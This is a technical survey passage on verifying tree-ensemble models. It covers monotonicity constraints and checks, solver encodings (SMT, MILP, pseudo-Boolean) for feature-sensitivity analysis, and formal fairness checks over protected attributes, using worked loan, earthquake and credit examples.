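Only B is a monotonicity property. The others limit the score on part of the domain. Every model that satisfies C also satisfies D, so if C fails, checking D shows whether it also fails on flat ground, where spreading is least plausible.

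Kumar checked two XGBoost models and three explainable boosting machines (EBMs). One XGBoost model was constrained so that its predictions could move only in the expected direction as groundwater depth, distance or shaking increased. One EBM had a constraint on shaking only, and another had constraints on all four features.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
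| XGBoost, three constraints | fails | holds | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | fails | holds | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, all features constrained | fails | holds | holds | holds | 67.2% |

In the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver Z3 found a violation of B in less than a second. Raising the acceleration from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15.

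Proving B for the constrained XGBoost model took much longer with two copies, at 480 seconds. Kumar then checked the 100 trees one at a time, which took 0.6 seconds in total. This shortcut suits constrained models because the training constraint is meant to make every tree monotone. For an unconstrained model, a failed per-tree check would not have shown whether the whole ensemble was monotone.

The same caution applies to the unconstrained EBM. Kumar counts it as violating B because its curve for shaking has 272 segments that fall as shaking increases. In principle, other terms involving shaking could offset these falls, as T1 does for T2. This is unlikely, because 116 of the 120 site profiles sampled for unconstrained EBMs violated B.

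The constraints reduced accuracy by 13.2 percentage points for XGBoost, and by 9.6 points for the EBM with a constraint on shaking alone. About 58% of the sites had no spreading, so always predicting "no spreading" would give about 58% accuracy. Kumar trained 33 variants with different sizes and settings to look for a better compromise. The unconstrained variants reached 74.0% to 84.2% accuracy, and the constrained ones reached 67.2% to 70.5%. None combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance.

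Even the EBM with constraints on every feature broke rule A, predicting a 50.3% probability of spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m. The constraints kept its predicted risk from rising with depth but did not force it below 50% by 5 m. Kumar recommends training a model, verifying it, adding constraints based on the counterexamples, and verifying it again.

### Building monotonicity into training

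Boosting libraries let users choose a direction for each feature. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the setting (1, −1) makes the score increase with the first feature and decrease with the second, while 0 leaves a feature unconstrained.

The library enforces the direction as it builds each tree. It does not allow a split on an increasing feature to give the lower side a higher value than the upper side. Splits further down could still produce leaves in the wrong order, so the library also limits the values of all later leaves on each side.

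*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how the LightGBM library set these limits on leaf values at the time. If the two sides of a split had values of 0.3 and 0.6, LightGBM took the midpoint, 0.45. Every later leaf on the 0.3 side had to stay at or below 0.45, and every later leaf on the 0.6 side at or above it.

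This is stricter than necessary. In their example, a second feature splits the upper side into leaves with values of 0.5 and 0.8. Some points on the lower side have a true value of 0.7 and lie opposite the 0.8 leaf, so predicting 0.7 for them would not violate monotonicity. LightGBM predicts 0.45. A method that keeps one upper limit for the whole lower side allows 0.5, and a slower method that tracks which leaves lie opposite each other allows 0.7. On census data, their best method reduced the training objective's loss by up to 1% early in training, but only by about 0.1% at its best point.

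All three methods still require each tree to be monotone by itself. With an increasing constraint on income, none of them could have produced T2, although the full loan model is monotone. Constraints can also stop trees from growing. XGBoost's histogram-based training considers only a limited number of thresholds, and if the constraint rules out all of them at a node, the node isn't split.

The accuracy lost to monotonicity constraints varies widely. Koklev compared the AUC of constrained and unconstrained models on five credit datasets with three boosting libraries. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. On the largest dataset, with 829,347 loans for training, constraints lowered AUC by about 0.1% or less. The largest losses, 2.0% to 2.9%, occurred on Polish bankruptcy data, where 41 of 64 features had constraints.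 On that dataset, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%.

Koklev expects a constraint to reduce predictive performance more when it conflicts with the patterns in the data. The earthquake models fit this expectation, but the bladder cancer model does not. Abbas and colleagues constrained seven of its 18 features, and AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.723, a difference that could be due to chance. The constrained model made almost no use of tumour stage and relied on other features instead. The earthquake models had only four features, which may have left them fewer alternatives.

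Another option is to repair a model after training. Bonakdarpour and colleagues keep the splits of each tree in a random forest and make the smallest change to the leaf values, measured by squared differences, that puts every relevant pair in the right order. Chen and colleagues' method for security classifiers alternates between training and repair, and can enforce monotonicity among several other properties.

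Checking is still useful when such methods exist. A lender may have bought a model or trained it without constraints, and the exact test can show that the model is already monotone, so the lender need not retrain it. If the model is not monotone, the test identifies the threshold where the score falls. A check can also catch errors in the training software. Sharma and Wehrheim found violations in 2 of 10 LightGBM models trained with monotone constraints. The H2O library has its own consistency check for constrained trees, but it is off by default, according to the library's documentation page *monotone_constraints*.

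If a model uses both tumour stage and a risk category derived from it, a monotonicity constraint on stage does not constrain the category's effect. Abbas and colleagues removed such derived features before training. A verifier that varies stage while holding the category fixed would also miss this effect, so the property has to specify how the two change together.

### Searching for violations without a proof

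Some monotonicity checks only test a model on selected inputs. They are easy to apply and need no access to the trees.

Abbas and colleagues used a test of this kind. For each patient, they changed one feature to the next-worse value in the data, kept the other features fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of cases for tumour stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer. It also fell in 19.7% of cases for the number of tumours, although patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial. AUC, calibration and a standard ranking of feature importance had not revealed the problem. The test resembles one step of the exact method, but it covers only patients in the dataset.

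Random inputs can easily reveal violations elsewhere when those violations are common. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) reports testing ten models on 10,000 random points each. Between 0.61% and 35.45% of the points showed non-monotone behaviour, depending on the model.

For rarer ones, Sharma and Wehrheim developed verification-based testing, which they also presented in 2020 under the title *Higher income, larger loan?*. It treats the model as a black box and works as follows:

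1. Collect the model's predictions for a set of mostly random inputs.
2. Train a single decision tree to imitate these predictions.
3. Use Z3 to find pairs of inputs for which the tree violates monotonicity, and vary them to cover more of the tree.
4. Try the pairs on the original model. If one is a real violation, report it.
5. Otherwise, add the pairs on which the tree and the model disagree to the training data, train a new tree and repeat.

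They tested 90 models, trained with nine learning algorithms on ten datasets. Their method found violations in 68 models, compared with 58 for random testing that spreads its inputs widely and 42 for a standard property-based testing tool. Only their method found the violations in the constrained LightGBM models.

Every violation that verification-based testing reports is real, because the method confirms it on the original model. A failed search is inconclusive, because the original model may not be monotone even if Z3 proves that the imitation tree is. In nine models, the other two methods found violations that verification-based testing had missed. These models had low accuracy, and the imitation trees probably matched them poorly.

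Testing can miss violations even with a very large number of inputs. Kumar searched for violations of rule C in the unconstrained earthquake model using a regular grid of 200 values per feature. The program evaluated 1.6 billion points in 184 seconds and found none, while Z3 found a violation in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip 5 m wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, on ground with a slope below 0.05%.

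## Searching for two inputs that receive different decisions

Monotonicity depends only on how the score changes at each threshold, but feature sensitivity also depends on the score before the change. In the loan model, moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 always lowers the score by 1. This changes the decision in the earlier example, where the applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 30. If the debt were 10 instead, the score would fall from 1.55 to 0.55 and the decision would stay the same.

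A verifier therefore has to search for two complete inputs, which it does by encoding two linked copies of the model as constraints for a solver. Any solution gives a counterexample pair. If no solution exists, the model is not sensitive to the chosen feature set S.

### Encoding two copies of the ensemble

Each copy has one true-or-false variable for every threshold, which represents a comparison such as "income is below 50". The solver assigns values to these variables instead of choosing an income, because the score depends only on the results of the comparisons.

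Some results contradict each other. For example, an income below 50 must also be below 55. If a feature has K thresholds in increasing order, and the variables p1 to pK are 1 for true and 0 for false, the ordering constraints are

p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pK.

Every leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Further constraints ensure that exactly one leaf variable per tree is 1 and that the comparisons on the path to that leaf have the outcomes that lead to it. The score is then the sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf's variable.

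The encoding sets each threshold variable equal to its counterpart in the other copy, but only for features outside S. The two applicants' incomes then lie between the same thresholds, so the program can give both the same income.

The last two constraints require opposite decisions with a margin p. The sigmoid function is not linear, but it always increases, so a limit on the probability is equivalent to a limit on the score. The limit is

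δ = ln((0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p)).

One input must score at least δ and the other at most −δ. Scores are log-odds, so probability margins of 0.04, 0.1 and 0.15 on either side of 0.5 correspond to δ values of about 0.16, 0.41 and 0.62.

The encoding grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, the two copies need 6,400 leaf variables, but the solver may have to search among 2^500 combinations of leaves.

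### The constraints for the loan model

Suppose group is the free feature. For the first applicant, let i = 1 if income is below 50, d = 1 if debt is below 20, and g = 1 if the group is 0. The leaf variables are l1 and l2 for T1 (values −1 and 1), l3, l4 and l5 for T2 (values 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5), and l6 and l7 for T3 (values 0.3 and −0.7). If T2 tests debt first, the constraints are:

- T1: l1 = i and l2 = 1 − i
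- T2: l3 + l4 = d, l5 = 1 − d, l3 ≤ i and l4 ≤ 1 − i
- T3: l6 = g and l7 = 1 − g

The second applicant has the same constraints with the variables i′, d′, g′ and l1′ to l7′. Two equalities, i = i′ and d = d′, link the applicants, while g and g′ are independent. The decisions add

−l1 + l2 + 0.5·l3 + 0.25·l4 − 0.5·l5 + 0.3·l6 − 0.7·l7 ≥ δ

−l1′ + l2′ + 0.5·l3′ + 0.25·l4′ − 0.5·l5′ + 0.3·l6′ − 0.7·l7′ ≤ −δ.

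There are no ordering constraints because each feature has only one threshold.

At a margin of 0.04, the solver finds i = d = 0, g = 1 and g′ = 0, the pair with scores of 0.8 and −0.2. At a margin of 0.1, the second score would have to be −0.41 or lower, which rules out this pair. No other choice of income and debt gives scores on opposite sides of zero, so the constraints have no solution. This proves that group cannot change a decision by that margin.

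A solver stops at the first pair it finds. As Naik and colleagues point out, one pair does not show how much of the input space has the same problem.

### Three ways to state the question

An SMT formula can express the search almost literally. In *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues used Z3 to search for values x of the unprotected features and two settings y1 and y2 of the protected ones for which the model assigns different classes to (x, y1) and (x, y2). They ran 110 tests on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and found such a pair in all but two. The average time ranged from 0.36 seconds on data about firefighters' promotions to 87 seconds on German credit data, where the longest test took 1,062 seconds.

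Ignatiev and colleagues also showed that it is enough to let one protected feature differ at a time. Suppose changing both gender and age turns an approval into a rejection. Changing gender first produces an intermediate applicant, whom the model either approves or rejects, so one of the two changes must alter the decision. This shortcut fails when a pair must also satisfy a margin δ. If δ is 1 and the score goes from 1 to 0 to −1, the first and last applicants form a pair, but the intermediate applicant does not form a pair with either of them.

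In MILP form, the trees become linear constraints like those above, following the encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues. They designed it to find the smallest change to one known input. A sensitivity check has two unknown inputs, so it needs a second copy of the constraints. Only the threshold variables have to be whole numbers. The leaf variables can be allowed any value from 0 to 1, because the constraints force each one to be 0 or 1 once the thresholds are settled. With i = 0 and d = 1, for example, l5 and l3 must be 0, so l4 must be 1. An MILP solver tries different values for its whole-number variables, and this design gives it fewer to try.

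SensPB, a tool that Ahmad and colleagues presented in 2025, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints. Each node has a variable that is true if the input visits the node, and implications describe the input's path. For example, if an input visits the root of T2 (r) and its debt is below 20 (d), it must visit the node that tests income (n). This implication becomes the linear constraint r + d − n ≤ 1.

Another constraint allows only one active leaf per tree, and correct scores depend on it. The implications alone would let the solver mark extra leaves as visited and add their values to the total. Ahmad and colleagues, however, call the constraint an optional aid to the solver.

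They argue that this format suits the problem because arithmetic appears only in the final sums. A general SMT encoding may make that structure harder for the solver to exploit.

### How SensPB rounds leaf values

Pseudo-Boolean solvers need whole-number weights, as Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, explain, while leaf values are usually fractions. SensPB multiplies each leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds the result. The direction of rounding always makes the constraints easier to satisfy:

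- For the input that must score at least δ, leaf values are rounded up and the limit αδ is rounded down.
- For the input that must score at most −δ, leaf values are rounded down and the limit −αδ is rounded up.

Every real counterexample pair therefore also satisfies the rounded constraints, so the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that no real pair exists.

A reported pair is less certain because of rounding. In an ensemble of m trees, each score includes m rounded leaf values, and its limit is also rounded. Each rounding introduces an error of less than 1 after multiplication by α, so either score can miss its limit by at most (m + 1)/α.

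The loan model shows the effect at a margin of 0.1, where no real pair exists. With α = 2, both limits round to 0. For an income of 60 and a debt of 30, the rounded scores are 2 for group 0 and −1 for group 1, so SensPB would report a pair. The true score for group 1 is −0.2, which is above the limit of −0.41. With α = 10, the limits are 4 and −4, and the rounded score for group 1 is −2. This rules out the false pair, and the constraints have no solution.

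The user can run a reported pair through the original model to check whether the pair meets the margin. If it does not, the user can raise α and search again. A finite ensemble can produce only finitely many scores, so a large enough α removes all false pairs.

Higher precision added little time to the search in a test on a model with 60 trees. As Ahmad and colleagues raised α from 100 to 1,000,000, the time stayed between 15.7 and 22.4 seconds. At the highest setting, the possible error in a score was 0.00006. The margin had a larger effect on the time. The search took 16 seconds at a margin of 0.15 but 1,100 seconds at 0.4.

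### SensPB against SMT and Veritas

Ahmad and colleagues tested SensPB on 13 XGBoost models. Eight came from earlier work on robustness, and they trained the other five on random data. Each run let one feature vary and used a margin of 0.15, with α set to ten times the number of trees and a time limit of one hour. They also wrote an SMT version of the check for comparison. Both versions used Z3, so they differed mainly in their encoding. A dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver performed about as well as Z3.

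The table gives times in seconds for seven of the models. "Limit" means that the tool reached one hour.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | SensPB, average | SensPB, longest | SMT, average | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 11 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 23 | 57.2 | 198.1 |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 106 | 346.2 |
| MNIST, two digits | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.9 | 15.3 | limit | limit |
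| Largest synthetic model | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16.5 | 124.5 | limit | not tested |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 23 | 330.7 | limit | limit | out of memory |
| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 | limit | limit | limit |

The encodings were equally fast on the smallest models, but SMT reached the time limit on eight of the 13. SensPB also reached it for at least one feature of the IJCNN and Higgs models, so the averages for these models understate how long a full answer takes. Both models have trees of depth 8. The synthetic model was much easier, with at least twice as many trees but a depth of only 6.

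These runs proved that none of the ten pixels tested in the MNIST model could change the model's decision by the required margin, and they found counterexamples for all eight features of the Cod-rna model.

The comparison with Veritas is indirect because Veritas had to search for the largest difference in score between two inputs that differ only in the free feature. Finding this maximum can take longer than finding any such pair with different decisions, and the two inputs that reach it may receive the same decision. In the loan model, changing group always shifts the score by 1, so Veritas could return two applicants who both get the loan.

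Ahmad and colleagues also stopped Veritas early and counted the features for which its result was at least as good as SensPB's. They treated any sufficiently large difference in output as a success for Veritas, even if both inputs got the same decision. With the same time as SensPB, Veritas matched or beat it on 82% of features in one breast cancer model and on none in the Cod-rna model. After an hour, it did so on 37.5% of features in the Cod-rna model.

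### What SViM adds to the MILP

SViM (Varshney et al., 2026) again uses MILP, partly because an MILP solver can also optimise a quantity, such as how realistic a pair of inputs is. It adds two kinds of constraint to the doubled encoding.

The first concerns leaves that the free features cannot affect. If no comparison on the path to a leaf uses a feature in S, both inputs get the same result at every node on that path, so either both reach the leaf or neither does. SViM therefore sets the two leaf variables equal. In the loan model with group free, this applies to all five leaves of T1 and T2.

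The second addition is a shorter gap constraint. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a difference of at least 2δ. The unaffected leaves contribute equally to both scores and cancel out. For the loan model, this leaves

0.3·(l6 − l6′) − 0.7·(l7 − l7′) ≥ 2δ.

The left side is at most 1. At a margin of 0.15, 2δ is 1.24, so this inequality alone rules out any pair, whatever the income and debt. At a margin of 0.1, 2δ is 0.81, so the inequality doesn't rule one out. The original gap constraints are still necessary because a large difference can occur without a change of decision.

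Neither addition changes the set of solutions. Both follow from the original constraints, so every old solution satisfies them. SViM also keeps all the original constraints, so no new solutions can appear.

Redundant constraints can still help because an MILP solver first solves a relaxed problem in which whole-number variables may be fractions. Suppose i = d = 0.5 in both copies. The original constraints allow l3 = 0.5 and l4 = 0 for one applicant, and l3′ = 0 and l4′ = 0.5 for the other. T2 then gives 0 for the first and −0.125 for the second, although their incomes and debts are the same. Setting the leaf variables equal excludes this false difference before the solver has to try whole numbers.

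SViM also has the solver maximise the difference between the two scores. Any valid pair is enough for a sensitivity check, but the objective guides the solver when it has several options to explore.

Varshney and colleagues removed the added constraints one at a time to measure the effect of each. Together, the constraints made the search up to ten times as fast. With the shorter gap constraint in place, setting the leaf variables equal made little further difference.

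### Models with more than two classes

SensPB handles only two classes. SViM extends the check to models that have a separate group of trees, and so a separate score, for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^(score) for each class by the sum of e^(score) over all classes.

A query names two different classes, A and B. The first input must get class A with a probability at least r times that of every other class, and the second input must get class B in the same way. The probabilities for one input share a denominator, which cancels, so the condition on the first input becomes

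f_A(x) ≥ f_c(x) + ln r for every class c other than A.

This condition is linear in the leaf variables. For example, a ratio of 2 requires a lead of 0.69 in score. The condition on the second input has the same form, with B in place of A.

The shorter gap constraint applies here too. The model must score A above B by at least ln r on the first input, and B above A by at least ln r on the second. Adding the two conditions cancels the unaffected leaves, as before. Swapping the inputs also swaps the classes, so the order of A and B doesn't matter, and a model with ten classes has 45 pairs to check for each set of free features.

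### How SViM performed

Varshney and colleagues tested SViM on 36 XGBoost ensembles from 18 datasets. Each run used one processor core and had a one-hour limit. They compared SViM with SensPB and with the doubled MILP encoding without their additions.

| | SViM | SensPB | Plain MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts in 1,290 runs with two classes | 0 | 205 | 153 |
| SViM's average speed-up, two classes | – | about 5× | about 8× |
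| Timeouts in 538 runs with several classes | 0 | not applicable | 256 |
| SViM's average speed-up, several classes | – | not applicable | about 15× |

The speed-ups exclude runs that took less than a second. The paper's conclusion gives the factor of 5 as a maximum, not an average. The plain MILP was slower than SensPB on average but timed out less often.

The abstract mentions ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, but no tested model had both that many trees and that depth. The models with 800 trees had an average depth of 4 or 5, and the models of depth 8 had 60 trees. The runs with two classes used gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A margin in probability must be below 0.5, so these are probably limits on the score. If so, they correspond to probability margins of about 0.12, 0.23 and 0.32.

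With several classes, SViM's speedup over the plain MILP came from the larger models. On one model of forest cover with 100 trees of depth 6, SViM averaged 139 seconds and the plain MILP averaged 3,086, counting each timeout as two hours. On a model of wine quality, SViM took 3.83 seconds and the plain MILP took 3.89.

Varshney and colleagues also adapted Veritas to handle several classes and gave it 20 minutes per run. On the wine model, it found as large a gap as SViM did. On a small model of iris flowers, its gap was 2% of SViM's, and on the six larger models it found nothing comparable. Veritas was again maximising a difference, while the other tools only had to find a valid pair.

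A final experiment freed one to five randomly chosen features at once, with 430 runs for each number of features. SViM ran faster when more features were free. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to a smaller search space, since fewer features have to agree, but each free feature also gives the solver two values to choose instead of one. Another likely reason is that pairs become easier to find, because any pair that works for one free feature also works for a larger set that contains that feature.

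## Checking fairness with respect to protected attributes

A feature-sensitivity check becomes a fairness check when the free features are protected attributes such as sex or race. The model passes if no person's decision changes when only these attributes change. The loan model fails this check because moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 always lowers the score by 1. For applicants with an income of 50 or more and a debt of 20 or more, the score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, which changes the decision. This counts as a violation at a probability margin of 0.04 but not at 0.1, so a lender that calls the model fair should also state the margin.

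### Individual fairness and causal discrimination

The property is a special case of individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed this principle as a condition on every two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different the two people are for the task. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x, and D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, D is often the difference between the two approval probabilities.

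The fairness check sets d to 0 for pairs of people who differ only in protected attributes and to 1 for all other pairs, which leaves the latter unrestricted. A tree ensemble always gives the same input the same decision, so D is either 0 or 1, and the condition requires equal decisions for pairs with d = 0. The condition would be stricter if the lender approved applicants at random, using the model's probabilities. The loan model would then fail for every combination of income and debt. Even with a low income and a high debt, the probability falls from 0.23 in group 0 to 0.10 in group 1.

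Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the measure d, and considered the lack of an agreed measure one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. The fairness check needs only a list of protected attributes in place of d.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced the related notion of causal discrimination in 2017, together with a testing tool called Themis. According to *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022), Themis generates random inputs and looks for ones whose decision changes when the protected attributes change. The causal discrimination score is the fraction of all inputs for which this happens. Calzavara and colleagues consider a proof of fairness for all inputs especially useful for minorities, because a test set may contain few of their members.

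"Causal" here refers to the effect of changing an input to the model. The check does not account for how sex or race might have influenced a person's income or debt.

### Proxies and deleted attributes

A model can disadvantage a group without using the protected attribute. Suppose T3 split on postcode instead of group, and nearly everyone in group 1 lived in the postcodes that receive −0.7. The model would pass a check on group because no tree splits on it, but nearly everyone in group 1 would still score 1 point lower.

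Dwork and colleagues list this among the practices that fairness rules should prevent. A well-known example is redlining, in which lenders deny services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes that researchers have documented discrimination under race-blind rules in education, housing, credit and criminal justice.

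A verifier can handle a known proxy by letting it vary together with the protected attribute. If both group and postcode are free, the modified loan model fails the check. But someone has to identify the proxies first, and Dwork and colleagues warn that a long record of online activity may reveal a person's group in ways nobody has recognised. Freeing too many features makes the requirement unreasonable. Income may be related to group, but if income is also free, the model passes only if income never changes a decision. Comparing approval rates between groups can expose the effect of unknown proxies, though this requires information about the population.

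Another objection is that a developer can pass the check by deleting the protected attribute. The proof is then immediate and needs no solver. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) describes this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, as extremely simple to guarantee but says it does not protect against indirect bias.

The check is more informative when the model still uses the attribute. Ignatiev and colleagues define unawareness by the model's decisions, so a model can use the attribute and still pass. For example, if T3 gave 0.3 to group 0 and 0.2 to group 1, group would affect every score but no decision. Developers may also have a reason to keep the attribute, since deleting it can leave training rows that are identical except for their outcomes.

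Ignatiev and colleagues use the same idea to check training data. Their algorithm groups rows that agree on all unprotected features. They define a dataset as biased if any group contains more than one outcome and more than one combination of protected feature values. The running time is linear in the number of rows.

In one example, a dataset of five rows records whether students enjoy a hike. Two standard software packages produced a decision tree that used only gender. The dataset passes the bias check, which compares rows that agree on all unprotected features. A tree that predicts a hike on sunny days without classes fits all five rows equally well, so the learning algorithm used gender although the data did not require it. The check is weak on data with many features because few rows then agree on all the unprotected ones.

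### When changing one attribute describes nobody

A solver may change a person's sex and leave everything else the same, even if no such person could exist. Cooper and Bousdira (2026) show in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* that this can lead to two kinds of error.

Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can raise a false alarm. Suppose a model has separate true-or-false features for male and female, and awards a bonus to men who have met their goals and to women who have met their goals. If a man has met his goals, changing "male" to false without changing "female" produces someone who is neither and gets no bonus. Everyone in the example is one or the other, so the decision depends only on the goals.

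A verifier can avoid this error by requiring exactly one feature of each category to be true and letting all features of the protected category change together. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) includes the first of these rules in its analysis. Omitting such rules can never make an unfair model pass, because a proof that covers all inputs, including impossible ones, still holds for the possible ones.

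The other error is to miss an unfair individual decision. Cooper and Bousdira imagine a country where only women can take three months of parental leave, and a model that gives a bonus only to men. A woman who took this leave gets no bonus, but she has no possible male counterpart, so no pair can show that the decision was unfair. The model as a whole still fails the check because women who did not take leave have male counterparts.

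Cooper and Bousdira therefore judge a decision by its explanations. An explanation is a minimal set of the person's feature values that guarantees the decision for every possible person who shares them. The woman's sex alone guarantees that she gets no bonus. Her leave also guarantees this, since only women can take it, but it applies to only some women. The definition keeps the more general explanation, her sex, which is a protected attribute, so the decision is unfair.

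This approach does not solve the problem of proxies. If the model denied the bonus to everyone who took the leave, "took leave" would count as a fair explanation, even though the rule would affect only women.

A decision can also have several explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a bank that refuses loans to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. It has two reasons to refuse an unemployed woman, each sufficient by itself. The bank can argue that it would have refused an unemployed man too, but it would also have refused her if she had a job. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, without constraints between features, a model passes the fairness check exactly when no explanation of any decision uses a protected attribute. The bank's model fails because employed women and employed men get different decisions.

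### Allowing small differences in other attributes

The check compares only people who are identical apart from the protected attributes. Individual fairness can also cover people who are similar, which may change the result. For example, a loan applicant in group 0 with an income of 60 and a debt of 19 gets the loan, and so does the same applicant in group 1, with a score of 0.55. But an applicant in group 1 with the same income and a debt of 21 scores −0.2 and is refused, so allowing debts to differ by 2 is enough to produce a pair with different decisions.

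Ranzato and colleagues measured this effect on random forests. For each person in a test set, or each community in the Crime dataset, they checked whether all similar inputs would get the same decision. They used abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis that follows a whole set of inputs through the trees at once. The table shows the percentage of test cases that passed.

| Dataset | Attribute treated as protected | Only this attribute may change | Only numerical features may change | Both kinds of change |
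|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | sex | 91.7 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | race | 48.0 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| Crime | state | 86.2 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| German credit | sex | 91.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Health (mortality) | sex and age group | 7.8 | 47.7 | 2.9 |

Selected numerical features could shift by 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age in the Adult data. Allowing these shifts together with a change of state cut the result for Crime from 86% to 32%. The numerical shifts alone lowered it to the same level, so the drop mainly shows that many communities lie close to a decision boundary, and reveals little about discrimination by state. Reporting the columns separately distinguishes discrimination from sensitivity to small numerical changes.

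A wider tolerance can only make the requirement harder to meet, so the rise from 31.8% to 32.1% for Crime cannot be a real effect. The difference is one community out of 399.

Ranzato and colleagues also used their analysis to train fairer trees. Their method, FATT, produces a single decision tree. It starts with a population of 32 trees, swaps branches between them, and favours trees with high accuracy and a high percentage of fair decisions on the training set. With both kinds of change allowed, the average percentage of test cases that passed rose from 46.7% for the random forests to 90.6% for the FATT trees, while average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.9%.

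Some of this improvement came from trees that barely distinguish between people. The tree for German credit had only two leaves and was 72% accurate, when predicting good credit for everyone would have been 71% accurate. As Dwork and colleagues noted, a model that gives everyone the same decision always satisfies individual fairness, so a fairness percentage means little without a measure of usefulness.

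When only the protected attribute could change, FATT reached practically 100% on all five datasets. A forest trained without the attribute would reach 100% too, so FATT's advantage is clearer when other features can also change. All these percentages were measured on test cases, so they do not guarantee fairness globally.

### Finding the people for whom a model is fair

A yes-or-no check on a whole model is often uninformative because almost every model fails, as in the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues. The two-stage method of Calzavara and colleagues instead identifies groups of people for whom the protected attribute never changes the decision.

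The first stage, a stability analysis, returns a list of boxes that together contain every input whose decision could change with the protected attributes. The boxes may also contain unaffected inputs. Calzavara and colleagues used an analyser from earlier work on the resilience of classifiers to attack, but they also explain how to obtain the boxes from the regions that VoTE enumerates. A program looks for pairs of regions that have different decisions and overlap in every unprotected feature, and adds them to the list. For the loan model, these are the two regions with an income of 50 or more and a debt of 20 or more, one for each group.

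The second stage, called synthesis, describes the inputs outside the boxes. Subtracting the boxes from the input space directly could produce an enormous number of pieces, so the algorithm builds short conditions instead:

1. For each box, list the single comparisons that place an input outside it.
2. Keep every comparison that avoids all the boxes. It is a proven fairness condition.
3. Combine the remaining comparisons in pairs, and keep the pairs that avoid all the boxes.
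4. Continue with longer combinations, skipping any that a proven condition already covers.

For the loan model, the algorithm finishes after step 2. Applicants with an income below 50 or a debt below 20 lie outside the affected area, so the lender can state that group never changes the decision for them.

Larger models need longer conditions. Suppose the stability analysis of another loan model returned two boxes:

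- **Box A:** income from 50 to below 80, and debt of 20 or more
- **Box B:** income of 70 or more, and debt from 10 to below 30

Four conditions together cover everything outside boxes A and B. The first two are single comparisons, income below 50 and debt below 10, each of which avoids both boxes. The third combines an income of 80 or more, which avoids A but overlaps B, with a debt of 30 or more, which avoids B but overlaps A. The fourth combines an income below 70 with a debt below 20.

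The method is sound because every condition it returns avoids all the boxes. If it runs to the end, the conditions cover everything outside the boxes. Some fair cases may still be uncertified if the stability analysis made the boxes larger than necessary. Stopping early leaves more cases uncertified, but the conditions already found remain valid.

### Coverage, times and limits

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on random forests with 5 to 13 trees of depth 5 or 6, using sex as the protected attribute. They stopped it after six rounds, so each condition contains at most six comparisons. The table gives the results for the largest forests, which have 13 trees of depth 6.

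| Dataset | Rows | Accuracy | Test cases inside a box | Random inputs inside a box | Time for six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 84.0% | 0.6% | 23.5% | about 30 minutes |
| German credit | 1,000 | 73.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% | 5 minutes |
| Health | 166,842 | 81.0% | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

For Adult and Health, the conditions covered every tested input outside the boxes. For German credit, they missed 4% of the test cases and 8.5% of the random inputs, but covered these too after a seventh round.

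Most of the coverage came from short conditions. The method certified over 90% of the Adult cases outside the boxes using at most four comparisons. Two comparisons were enough for nearly all the Health cases, and five were enough for about 80% of the German credit cases.

The algorithm can produce a very long list of conditions, so Calzavara and colleagues ranked them by how many additional people in the training data each one covered. The top 10 conditions certified around 90% of the test cases for Adult and Health, and the top 20 certified 80% for German credit. The conditions generalised less well to random inputs. For Adult, the top 20 covered only about 30% of these inputs.

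The highest-ranked condition for German credit describes applicants who have no checking account, known savings and no other instalment plans. Sex never changes the predicted credit risk for these applicants. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that savings provide enough information to assess them. The condition proves only that sex makes no difference, and other features may still affect the prediction.

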